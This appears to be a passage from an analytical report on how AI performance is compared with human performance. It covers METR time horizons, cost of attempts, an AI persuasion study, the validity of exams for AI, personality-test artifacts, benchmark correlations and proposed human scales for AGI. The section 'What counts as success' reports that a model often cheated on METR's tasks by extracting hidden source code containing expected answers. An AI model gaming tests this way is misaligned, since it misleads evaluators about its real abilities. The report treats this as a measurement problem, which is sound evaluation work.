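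ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons, treating the human completion times as uncertain. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could become about 4 or 23 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data therefore seem much better for comparing one AI with another than for comparing AI with people. However, the reanalysis couldn't rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

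Equal factors on this scale don't represent equal amounts of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

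#### What counts as success

The scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results for the same set of attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
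| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The last result is about 24 times the first. None of the three rules measures how the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

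There were already too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a claim that one model has three times the horizon of another is very weak if both horizons are above 16 hours.

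METR updated its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measuring tasks in hours of human work misses this difference because it counts a day of designing an evaluation the same as a day of fixing software.

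Everyday research work also gives shorter horizons than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of no more than about three hours, while METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more in the spring. The two figures cover different models, and OpenAI estimated the human times instead of measuring them, so the ratio between the figures can't be used to correct METR's horizons precisely. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, which exaggerates how well AI handles messy work. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, so the disagreement is mostly over how far to extrapolate from them.

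### Cost, speed and repeated attempts

A claim that compares only accuracy also leaves out cost. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, while the average crowd worker scored about 64% on a similar set. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times and, by an early estimate, cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. o3 was 1.4 times as accurate, but people solved more than 400 times as many puzzles per dollar. The cost comparison is now out of date because AI prices have fallen so much since then.

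Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the right answer. If an AI has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A user with a good set of tests for a computer program can keep the attempt that works, but extra answers to a legal question are of little use to a client who has no way to tell which one is right.

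Checking also takes time. Suppose an AI attempt costs $50 and succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task. A person paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking the result and does the whole task if the AI failed. On average, the person spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours and the total cost is $262, compared with three hours and $300 without AI. The work goes 1.4 times as fast but costs only about 13% less. These prices are invented, but AI use can be expensive in practice. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, according to OpenAI.

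### "Nearly 3x more effective" than canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" than professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children, a figure that has been widely reported.

Online survey participants each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to a charity. Before deciding, they had a text conversation with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p, after adjustment for differences such as how much people already supported the charity. The reported factor is 17.2/6.4, or about 2.7.

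This scale has a true zero and a unit that matters, but the zero is the amount people would have given anyway, so the AI didn't collect 2.7 times as much money. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher. If, for example, 50% of the canvassers' participants gave an average of 60p and 56% of the AI's gave an average of 73p, the averages over everyone would be 30p and 41p, and the AI would have collected about 1.4 times as much.

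The factor is also imprecise because the canvassers' gain is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0p to 12.8p. With the AI's lead held at the estimated 10.8p, a canvasser gain of 12.8p would make the AI 1.8 times as effective, and a gain of 1p would make it nearly 12 times as effective. The lead is better established, with an interval of 6.4p to 15.1p.

The same project measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far AI and several groups of people could shift opinions on British policy issues. The last column below divides the AI's shift by the people's.

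| Human persuaders | Their gain over the control group | AI's further lead | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |

AI outperformed every group, but the "nearly three times" figure would have been wrong for the same kind of canvassers if the study had measured only opinions.

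Much of the lead on opinions came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words on average, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Whether this comparison is fairer depends on its purpose. The unrestricted result is more relevant to a charity choosing how to staff an online chat, since the charity would get the AI's full speed. Supporting a claim that AI argues better word for word would require the restricted result. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run the speed-limited version for donations.

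The canvassers were experienced, and their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor. However, typing to strangers who could give at most £1 is an unusual version of their job. They might do better face to face, and the study can't show how well they or the AI would do at asking for £36.50.

Comparing the money raised per pound spent would change the factor again. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in pay and raised an extra 6.4p. If the AI's side of a conversation cost 20p, the AI raised more than 300 times as much per pound as the canvassers. Both would have lost money, though, because of the £1 limit.

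The gains were also short-lived. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the chance to donate it. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.

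## From test scores to general ability

A test score directly supports only a claim about that test. GPT-4's result showed that it could answer bar exam questions, whichever of Martínez's percentiles one uses. But most people who read about the result want to know things like whether GPT-4 could advise a client. Passing the exam is fairly good evidence that a person can do the job, but it is much less clear that it is good evidence for a machine.

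### Why exams work for people

People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, so an exam result tells us something about a person's other abilities. Earlier research summarised in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, someone who beats 98% of people on the first test has about an 88% chance of being above average on the second.

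Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, often called g. Each person gets one number, chosen to account for as much of the variation in scores across all the tests as possible. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, one factor accounts for 45% of the variation, and the rest is specific to single tests or due to chance. Ilić and Gignac give 40–50% as the usual range for people.

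The general factor is a statistical summary and needn't correspond to any single thing in the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes several rival explanations. In one, every test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. One score can predict another whether the correlation comes from a single cause or from these shared abilities.

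Universities and employers can also check a test against what people do afterwards. If applicants with higher marks go on to do better work, the marks are useful even if nobody knows why. This is harder for a licensing exam like the bar, because people who fail can't practise law, so nobody sees how good they would have been at it.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Correlations with other tests and with later performance are evidence of validity, but only for the kind of people who supplied the data. A maths test full of long word problems may measure maths ability in native speakers but mostly reading ability in people still learning the language.

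### The inference from people to machines

The argument from an exam score to an AI's ability usually goes like this:

1. The AI scored at a certain level on the exam.
2. People who score at that level have the ability.
3. Therefore, the AI has the ability.

Scoring higher than most people on a test doesn't show that an AI has more general ability than they do. The evidence linking test scores to general ability comes from people, and it can't establish that the link holds for machines.

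Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare two groups of people. They need measurement invariance, which roughly means that a score means the same thing in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a definition from 1993 to AI. If X is the test result, ξ the ability, g the group and F the distribution of results, the test is invariant when F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every level of ability y. This means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to.

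Suppose a person's exam mark is 20, plus 10 for each unit of skill at legal reasoning. An AI has memorized enough legal text to get 70 marks without any reasoning, and it gets 5 more for each unit of skill. A mark of 80 then indicates a skill of 6 in a person but only 2 in the AI, and a person with a skill of 2 would have got 40. The AI did match the person on the exam, and a higher mark would still indicate a better reasoner among AIs of this kind. But the exam can't be used to compare the AI's reasoning with the person's.

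Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that some human traits may not exist in AI at all. They compare giving an AI a human test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number even though the arm has no pulse. The analogy suits personality tests better than law exams. A correct answer about contract law is correct whoever gives it, so an AI's exam mark does measure how well it answers such questions, but it is unclear how far the result applies beyond the exam.

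### Memorised questions, new wordings and missing skills

In 2024, *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The article covered Stanford's AI Index, which compared AI systems with human baselines on benchmarks for abilities such as reading comprehension. In a blog post titled *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) objected that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability. The name only shows what the designers hoped to test.

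One of her reasons is contamination, meaning that the AI's training data included the test questions. If an AI has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can work out half of the other 70, it scores 65%, but it would score only 50% on new questions. Exam boards keep papers secret because seeing them in advance would inflate people's scores too. Outsiders often can't check an AI for contamination because developers don't publish their training data.

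Even a careful search for copied questions, like the one OpenAI did for the bar exam, can miss similar ones. Mitchell argues that a model may piece together an answer from these without having the general ability.

AI systems can also exploit accidental clues. Mitchell cites a system that classified photographs of skin tumours and treated a ruler as a sign of cancer, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. The system would do well on any test set with the same pattern, but badly in a clinic that put a ruler in every photograph.

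Rewording a question can reveal this kind of dependence. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on Mitchell's keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, gives an example. GPT-3 had beaten or nearly matched people on four tests of reasoning by analogy. One included questions such as what pqrs should change to if abc changes to abd. Mitchell and Martha Lewis wrote new versions that used a reordered alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. If m comes after s in the new alphabet, for instance, the answer is pqrm instead of pqrt. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. These models are old, so the result isn't a good guide to what AI can do now, but it shows that similar scores can come from different abilities.

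Some newer models are sensitive to the format of a question. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models 200 puzzles, each a patterned grid of symbols with the last cell missing. The models either chose from eight options or wrote their own answer.

| | Eight options | Own answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of nine per format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |
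| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead of the average person in one format and behind in the other. The second comparison is uncertain because it included only nine people, but the drop in Claude's own score between formats is far too large to be chance.

Legal work depends heavily on some skills that people taking the bar exam are assumed to have. A lawyer has to notice when a client has left out facts and ask for them, whereas the exam's essay questions supply them. A lawyer also has to remember what the client agreed to months earlier.

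Some of what we conclude about a person who passes an exam comes from knowing that the candidate is a person, and it is easy to credit this to the exam. Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 700 pass. Of those who pass, 693 can keep track of a client's instructions for a month, as can 288 of the 300 who fail. Someone who passes has a 99% chance of having this skill, but someone who fails still has a 96% chance. Now take an AI that we think has a 50% chance of having the skill before it takes the exam, and assume that passing is as strong a sign of the skill in an AI as in a person. Passing raises the AI's chance to only about 66%, because people with the skill are only 1.9 times as likely to pass as people without it.

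An AI system may well have these skills, especially if its developers have given it a way to keep notes, but the evidence would have to come from testing those skills.

### Checking whether a test measures the same thing

Researchers who study babies and animals can't assume that a correct response means what it would mean in an adult human. Mitchell's essay adapts their methods into six principles for testing AI. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments to rule out other explanations, and vary the test items. They should also study how a system reaches its answers, distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that has it but can't show it, and analyse failures, including their own negative results.

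Her example of a control experiment is the testing of Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans couldn't answer if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

Mitchell's group asked people and AI models to solve simple visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. When people got a puzzle right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. If both had solved 80 puzzles out of 100, people would have used the intended rule on 72 and the models on 56. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the numbers that represented colours in the text version of the puzzles, which people never saw. An unintended rule is good enough if the aim is only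 to solve these puzzles, but it makes success on other puzzles harder to predict.

Scores can also understate what a model can do. When the models got the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid, so their answers were wrong.

#### What is hard for people and for AI

If an exam measures the same ability in people and AI, the same questions should mostly be hard for both. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested this with 18 models on 549 questions from US school assessments and 504 from Cambridge English reading exams. For each question, it compared the share of students who answered correctly with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In the set of questions where models and students agreed most, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.56.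 On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, a few models gave the correct answer a higher probability when the question was harder for students.

These figures favour the models, because Säuberli and colleagues first adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students' answers. But the models were fairly small, and the best current ones might behave differently. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) reports that people's accuracy on standardised tests fell as the questions got harder, while AI's showed no clear decline. This is weaker evidence, because a model that gets nearly every question right can't show much of a decline.

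A mismatch in difficulty matters because we usually use a score to infer performance on questions that weren't on the test. A teacher can assume that a student who gets the hard questions right could also do the easy ones. Making the same assumption about AI helped put average people above experts on the Rosetta scale.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with eleven people on tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities. In one, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. People normally do this from memory. The models got a list of all their earlier moves, because they don't otherwise remember them from one turn to the next. People scored 0.90 out of 1 without the list and 0.98 with it, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. Even with the list, several models scored close to zero on the hardest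 version that used pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with text that added no information. The test therefore seems to measure memory in people, but in models it seems to measure something closer to the ability to use a picture.

They also compared which versions of the tests were hard for each model and for people. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.72 and 0.79, but the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. Perhaps models become more like people in this respect as they improve, though ten models and eleven people are too few to tell.

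A test may not measure the same thing when the same models take it in two languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of translated questions with that of the English versions, after allowing for how well the models did overall in each language. On average, 48.3% of the questions on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 31.8% on MMLU were unusually easy or hard in translation. Across all the questions, the typical shift in difficulty was enough to change a model's chance of answering a borderline question correctly by about 22 percentage points.

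#### Personality tests

The clearest failures come from personality tests. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. The questionnaire measures traits such as neuroticism and includes statements that point in opposite directions, like "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

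Suppose a person rates these two statements 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, while a model rates both 4. Adding half the difference between the two ratings to the midpoint of 3 gives a neuroticism score of 4 for the person and 3 for the model. Subtracting 3 from the average rating gives the tendency to agree with any statement, which is 0 for the person and 1 for the model. If the questionnaire had only asked about worrying, both would have looked equally neurotic.

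People who agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree less with the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait. For the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this bias towards one end of the scale, and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 statements. The bias was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear.

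A test can look reliable despite this bias, because a model that agrees with every statement answers very consistently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' answers looked consistent by the usual measure but lacked the five-trait structure found in people.

These results don't transfer directly to exams, where a tendency to agree doesn't earn marks. Strict measurement invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that researchers dispute the requirement, partly because surveys written for people fail it across cultures. It seems right not to hold AI tests to a standard that human tests don't meet. But the bias that Meyer and colleagues found is several times larger in models than in people, so the personality scores would still fail a slightly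 looser standard.

A more practical standard is whether a test predicts what a model does later, which is also how a university would judge an admissions test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), cited by Sühr and colleagues, examined human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found that scores did not predict how models would rank on related tasks. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of the bar exam, which would give many models both the exam and real legal work and check whether those with higher marks did the work better.

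### AI systems' scores also correlate

AI systems' scores on different tests are correlated, as people's are, so a high score on one test is evidence that a system will do well on others, even if it reaches its answers differently from how people do.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues looked at 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than the usual figure for people. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, together accounted for 82% of the variation. They admitted that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as one would expect with so few AI systems. Larger studies have found a stronger general factor. It accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study, and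 for 75% among 156 models on 10 benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' study.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks. One general dimension captured about half of the variation. A second, much smaller one was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced maths. This pattern fits Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the general dimension look stronger than it is.

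Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A new model that leads on maths and science will therefore probably do well on coding compared with other models.

But a correlation among models can't show how they compare with people. In the invented example below, the models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated.

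| | Exam | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Typical person | 70 | 80 |

Model C is the best model on both tests, but it beats the typical person only on the exam. If every model scored 60 points more on the puzzles, model C would beat the typical person on both tests, and the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests would still be 1.

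### Why the common factor may not be the human one

Krakauer points out that a collection of AI models is very different from a sample of people. Developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much of the same text their rivals use, and often aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. These practices can make scores rise together even if no shared ability underlies them.

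For example, suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another. Two models from 2026 score 80 and 90 on the first test and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. But across all four models, the correlation between scores on the two tests is about 0.95, because the later models are better at both.

Krakauer tried to reduce this problem by analysing models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have become more specialised. But the second group contained just four models, so the fall could easily be due to which models happened to have complete data.

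Epoch describes two possible reasons for the general dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, but a bar exam score would be good evidence about untested skills only in the deep world. In the contingent world, an AI could be excellent at legal questions and poor at remembering a client's instructions because its developer had worked on one and not the other.

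As Epoch says, the Claude dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, because it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Burnell and colleagues' results also suggest that a developer's choices can make abilities diverge. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50).

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, to see whether the general dimension still predicts their scores. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted are fairly close to this. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, which favours the deep world. For the picture version of the pattern puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09. Neither figure is precise with so few models. But people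 average about 81% on those picture puzzles, nearly twice their score on the text version, so the general dimension may miss some things that people find easy.

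## Attempts to build a common human scale

A bar exam percentile can't be compared directly with a human baseline on picture puzzles, because different people took the two tests. Four proposals try to solve this by comparing AI with people in the same way across many abilities. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's difficulty by how many people worldwide could answer it. Burnell and colleagues would test AI systems against a sample of educated adults. The other two define AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles of skilled adults.

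| Proposal | Reference population | Task set | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero and colleagues | Everyone alive, including children | Questions rated on 18 scales | None: a separate level for each scale |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | Tests of ten mental faculties | None: a separate percentile for each faculty |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A "well-educated adult", represented by pass marks | Tests of ten cognitive domains | A sum, with up to 10% from each domain |
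| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill in question | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The level reached on most tasks |

### Difficulty for the whole world

Romero and colleagues assign each question a level L = −log_B(p), where p is the fraction of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a tenth as many people succeed at each further level. A question everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 2% can answer is at level 1.7. An AI that can answer questions up to level 3 can do what about one person in 1,000 can do.

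A common human scale would be very useful if it worked. Most AI benchmarks have no human results, and the review by Wei and colleagues found that many existing human results are poor. METR already measures tasks by how long they take people, but Romero and colleagues note that those times come from a very specific group. Romero and colleagues want a scale that covers many abilities and that a language model can apply to any benchmark by reading the questions.

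The study started with text-only questions that people had already answered. These came from PISA (a test of 15-year-olds in 57 countries), TIMSS (maths and science for children of about 9 to 14), ICAR (a free set of reasoning tests), the UK Biobank health study, and a benchmark called ReliabilityBench. A language model then rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on the 18 scales of ADeLe, a system that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to read and finish the task.

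Next, language models estimated how people worldwide would do. In one PISA question, for example, students had to find a man's walking speed, and 19% got it right. The prompt included this figure and a description of the students, and the model had to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly in 2025, taking account of age, schooling, forgetting and health.

ADeLe's designers had assumed a base of about 10 on every scale. Their rule also added half a level, so the question that 2% can answer would be at level 2.2. To check the base, Romero and colleagues took the questions that mainly required a given ability, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rated level, and fitted a straight line to the averages. They merged related scales, such as the five for knowledge. The last column below shows what each base implies for a question at level 3.

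| Scale | Base B | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 |

An AI at level 3 on both knowledge and volume would look balanced on the original scales, even though far fewer people reach level 3 on volume than on knowledge. Converting both levels to the share of people who succeed makes them comparable in principle.

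However, the bases exaggerate the gap because they leave out where each line starts. The formula implies that everyone succeeds at level 0, but the fitted lines don't pass through that point. On those lines, knowledge questions are harder than volume questions at level 1. At level 3, about eleven times as many people can answer the knowledge questions as the volume questions, while the bases alone imply 250 times as many.

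The highest levels are also very hard to check. ReliabilityBench's human results come from 189 people, all of whom would probably fail a question that only one person in 33,000 can answer. They would probably all fail a one-in-a-million question too, so the data couldn't distinguish the two.

#### How good the estimates are

Romero and colleagues tested five language models by giving them the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asking for the rate among everyone who took the test. The models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

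Without a language model, assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup gives an average error of 6.8 points on ICAR and 12.9 on TIMSS. The models removed roughly half of that error on ICAR. On TIMSS, two models did slightly better than no adjustment and three did worse, though the two calculations used different samples of the data.

ICAR was also an easy test of the method because the subgroups were part of the whole sample. In one of the large ICAR samples, 66% of the participants were women, so the women's success rate largely determined the overall rate. Estimating the success rate of everyone alive from that of 15-year-old students is a much larger extrapolation. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so nobody can check the result.

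The size of the adjustment from students to the world population depends on the model. On PISA questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the students' success rates by 13 percentage points on average, while GPT-4.1's differed by 33. If the estimates were lower than the students' rates by these amounts, a question that half of the students answered correctly would have an estimated world success rate of 37% with DeepSeek v3.1 and 17% with GPT-4.1.

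The errors also depend on the country. For one group of countries in TIMSS, which included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real success rates. For another group, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues argue that this failure is predictable, since it grows with cultural distance from the text the models learned from. A scale for the whole world would still need good estimates for countries like Indonesia.

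Some scales hardly work at all. A base of 1.3 for spatial reasoning means that a correct answer to a level 5 question is only about three times as rare as one to a level 0 question. For understanding other people's minds, the slope was negative, so questions with higher ratings were easier, probably because there were so few questions at levels 3 and 4. The choice of questions may explain part of this, since Romero and colleagues excluded every question that needed a picture, which probably removed many of the hardest spatial ones.

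#### Is everyone the right comparison?

The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so "better than most people" is easier to achieve on this scale than among healthy, educated adults. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the choice of population matters little, because it only fixes the units, as the choice of a metre does. Once the scale exists, researchers can place any group on it and compare AI with that group.

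This is a good reply for comparisons on a single scale, but it is weaker for comparisons between scales, which were the reason for the calibration. Suppose 1% of all people can answer a certain chemistry question and 1% can pass a certain test of attention, so both are at the same level. Suppose also that half of all people have finished secondary school, including everyone who can answer the chemistry question, and that attention is unrelated to schooling. Among people who finished school, 2% can answer the chemistry question but still only 1% can pass the attention test, so the attention test is harder when that group is the reference. A metre doesn't have this problem, because changing its length changes all measured distances by the same factor.

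### A sample of educated adults

Burnell and colleagues propose measuring people directly by giving the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

The proposal calls for a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. It limits the sample to educated adults because the comparison is also meant to show how AI will do in real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education. This justifies excluding children better than it justifies excluding adults who left school early, since those adults deal with real-world situations too. Excluding them presumably raises the standard more for reasoning problems that resemble schoolwork than for recognising faces. The proposal also doesn't specify which countries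 the sample should represent.

The ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it for every faculty.

Giving everyone the same tools is difficult. If an AI system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its recall. Burnell and colleagues still want to test whole systems with their built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They let each test's designers decide which tools to allow.

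The proposal leaves open how to combine several tests into one score for a faculty. For example, memory includes both knowing facts and remembering particular events. Suppose a typical person scores 60 on a test of each, and an AI scores 98 on facts and 20 on events. With equal weights, the AI averages 59, just below the typical person. If facts count twice as much as events, it averages 72, well above the typical person. Reporting ten faculties separately avoids weighting them against each other, but someone still has to choose the weights within each one.

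The proposal has produced no results so far. Burnell and colleagues show three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They want the tests to be secret, so that AI can't train on them, and they want an independent party to check them.

### AGI as a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose tests showed the weakness in long-term memory mentioned earlier, do give scores for real systems. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. They divide those abilities into ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each domain contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% counts as AGI.

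| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

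The points in GPT-5's 57% score come from pass marks on many small tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues report no score for any person on the whole set. The score is therefore not a percentile, and it does not mean that GPT-5 is 57% as capable as an educated person.

A real well-educated adult might score far below 100%. Science, for instance, is worth 2%, and one way to earn all of it is to get the top mark in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. That mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test takers or higher. Social science and history work the same way, so a person taking this route would need top marks in six subjects. Probably few university graduates could do that without studying. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not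 someone with a degree, so the name "well-educated adult" makes the standard sound lower than it is.

#### The weights

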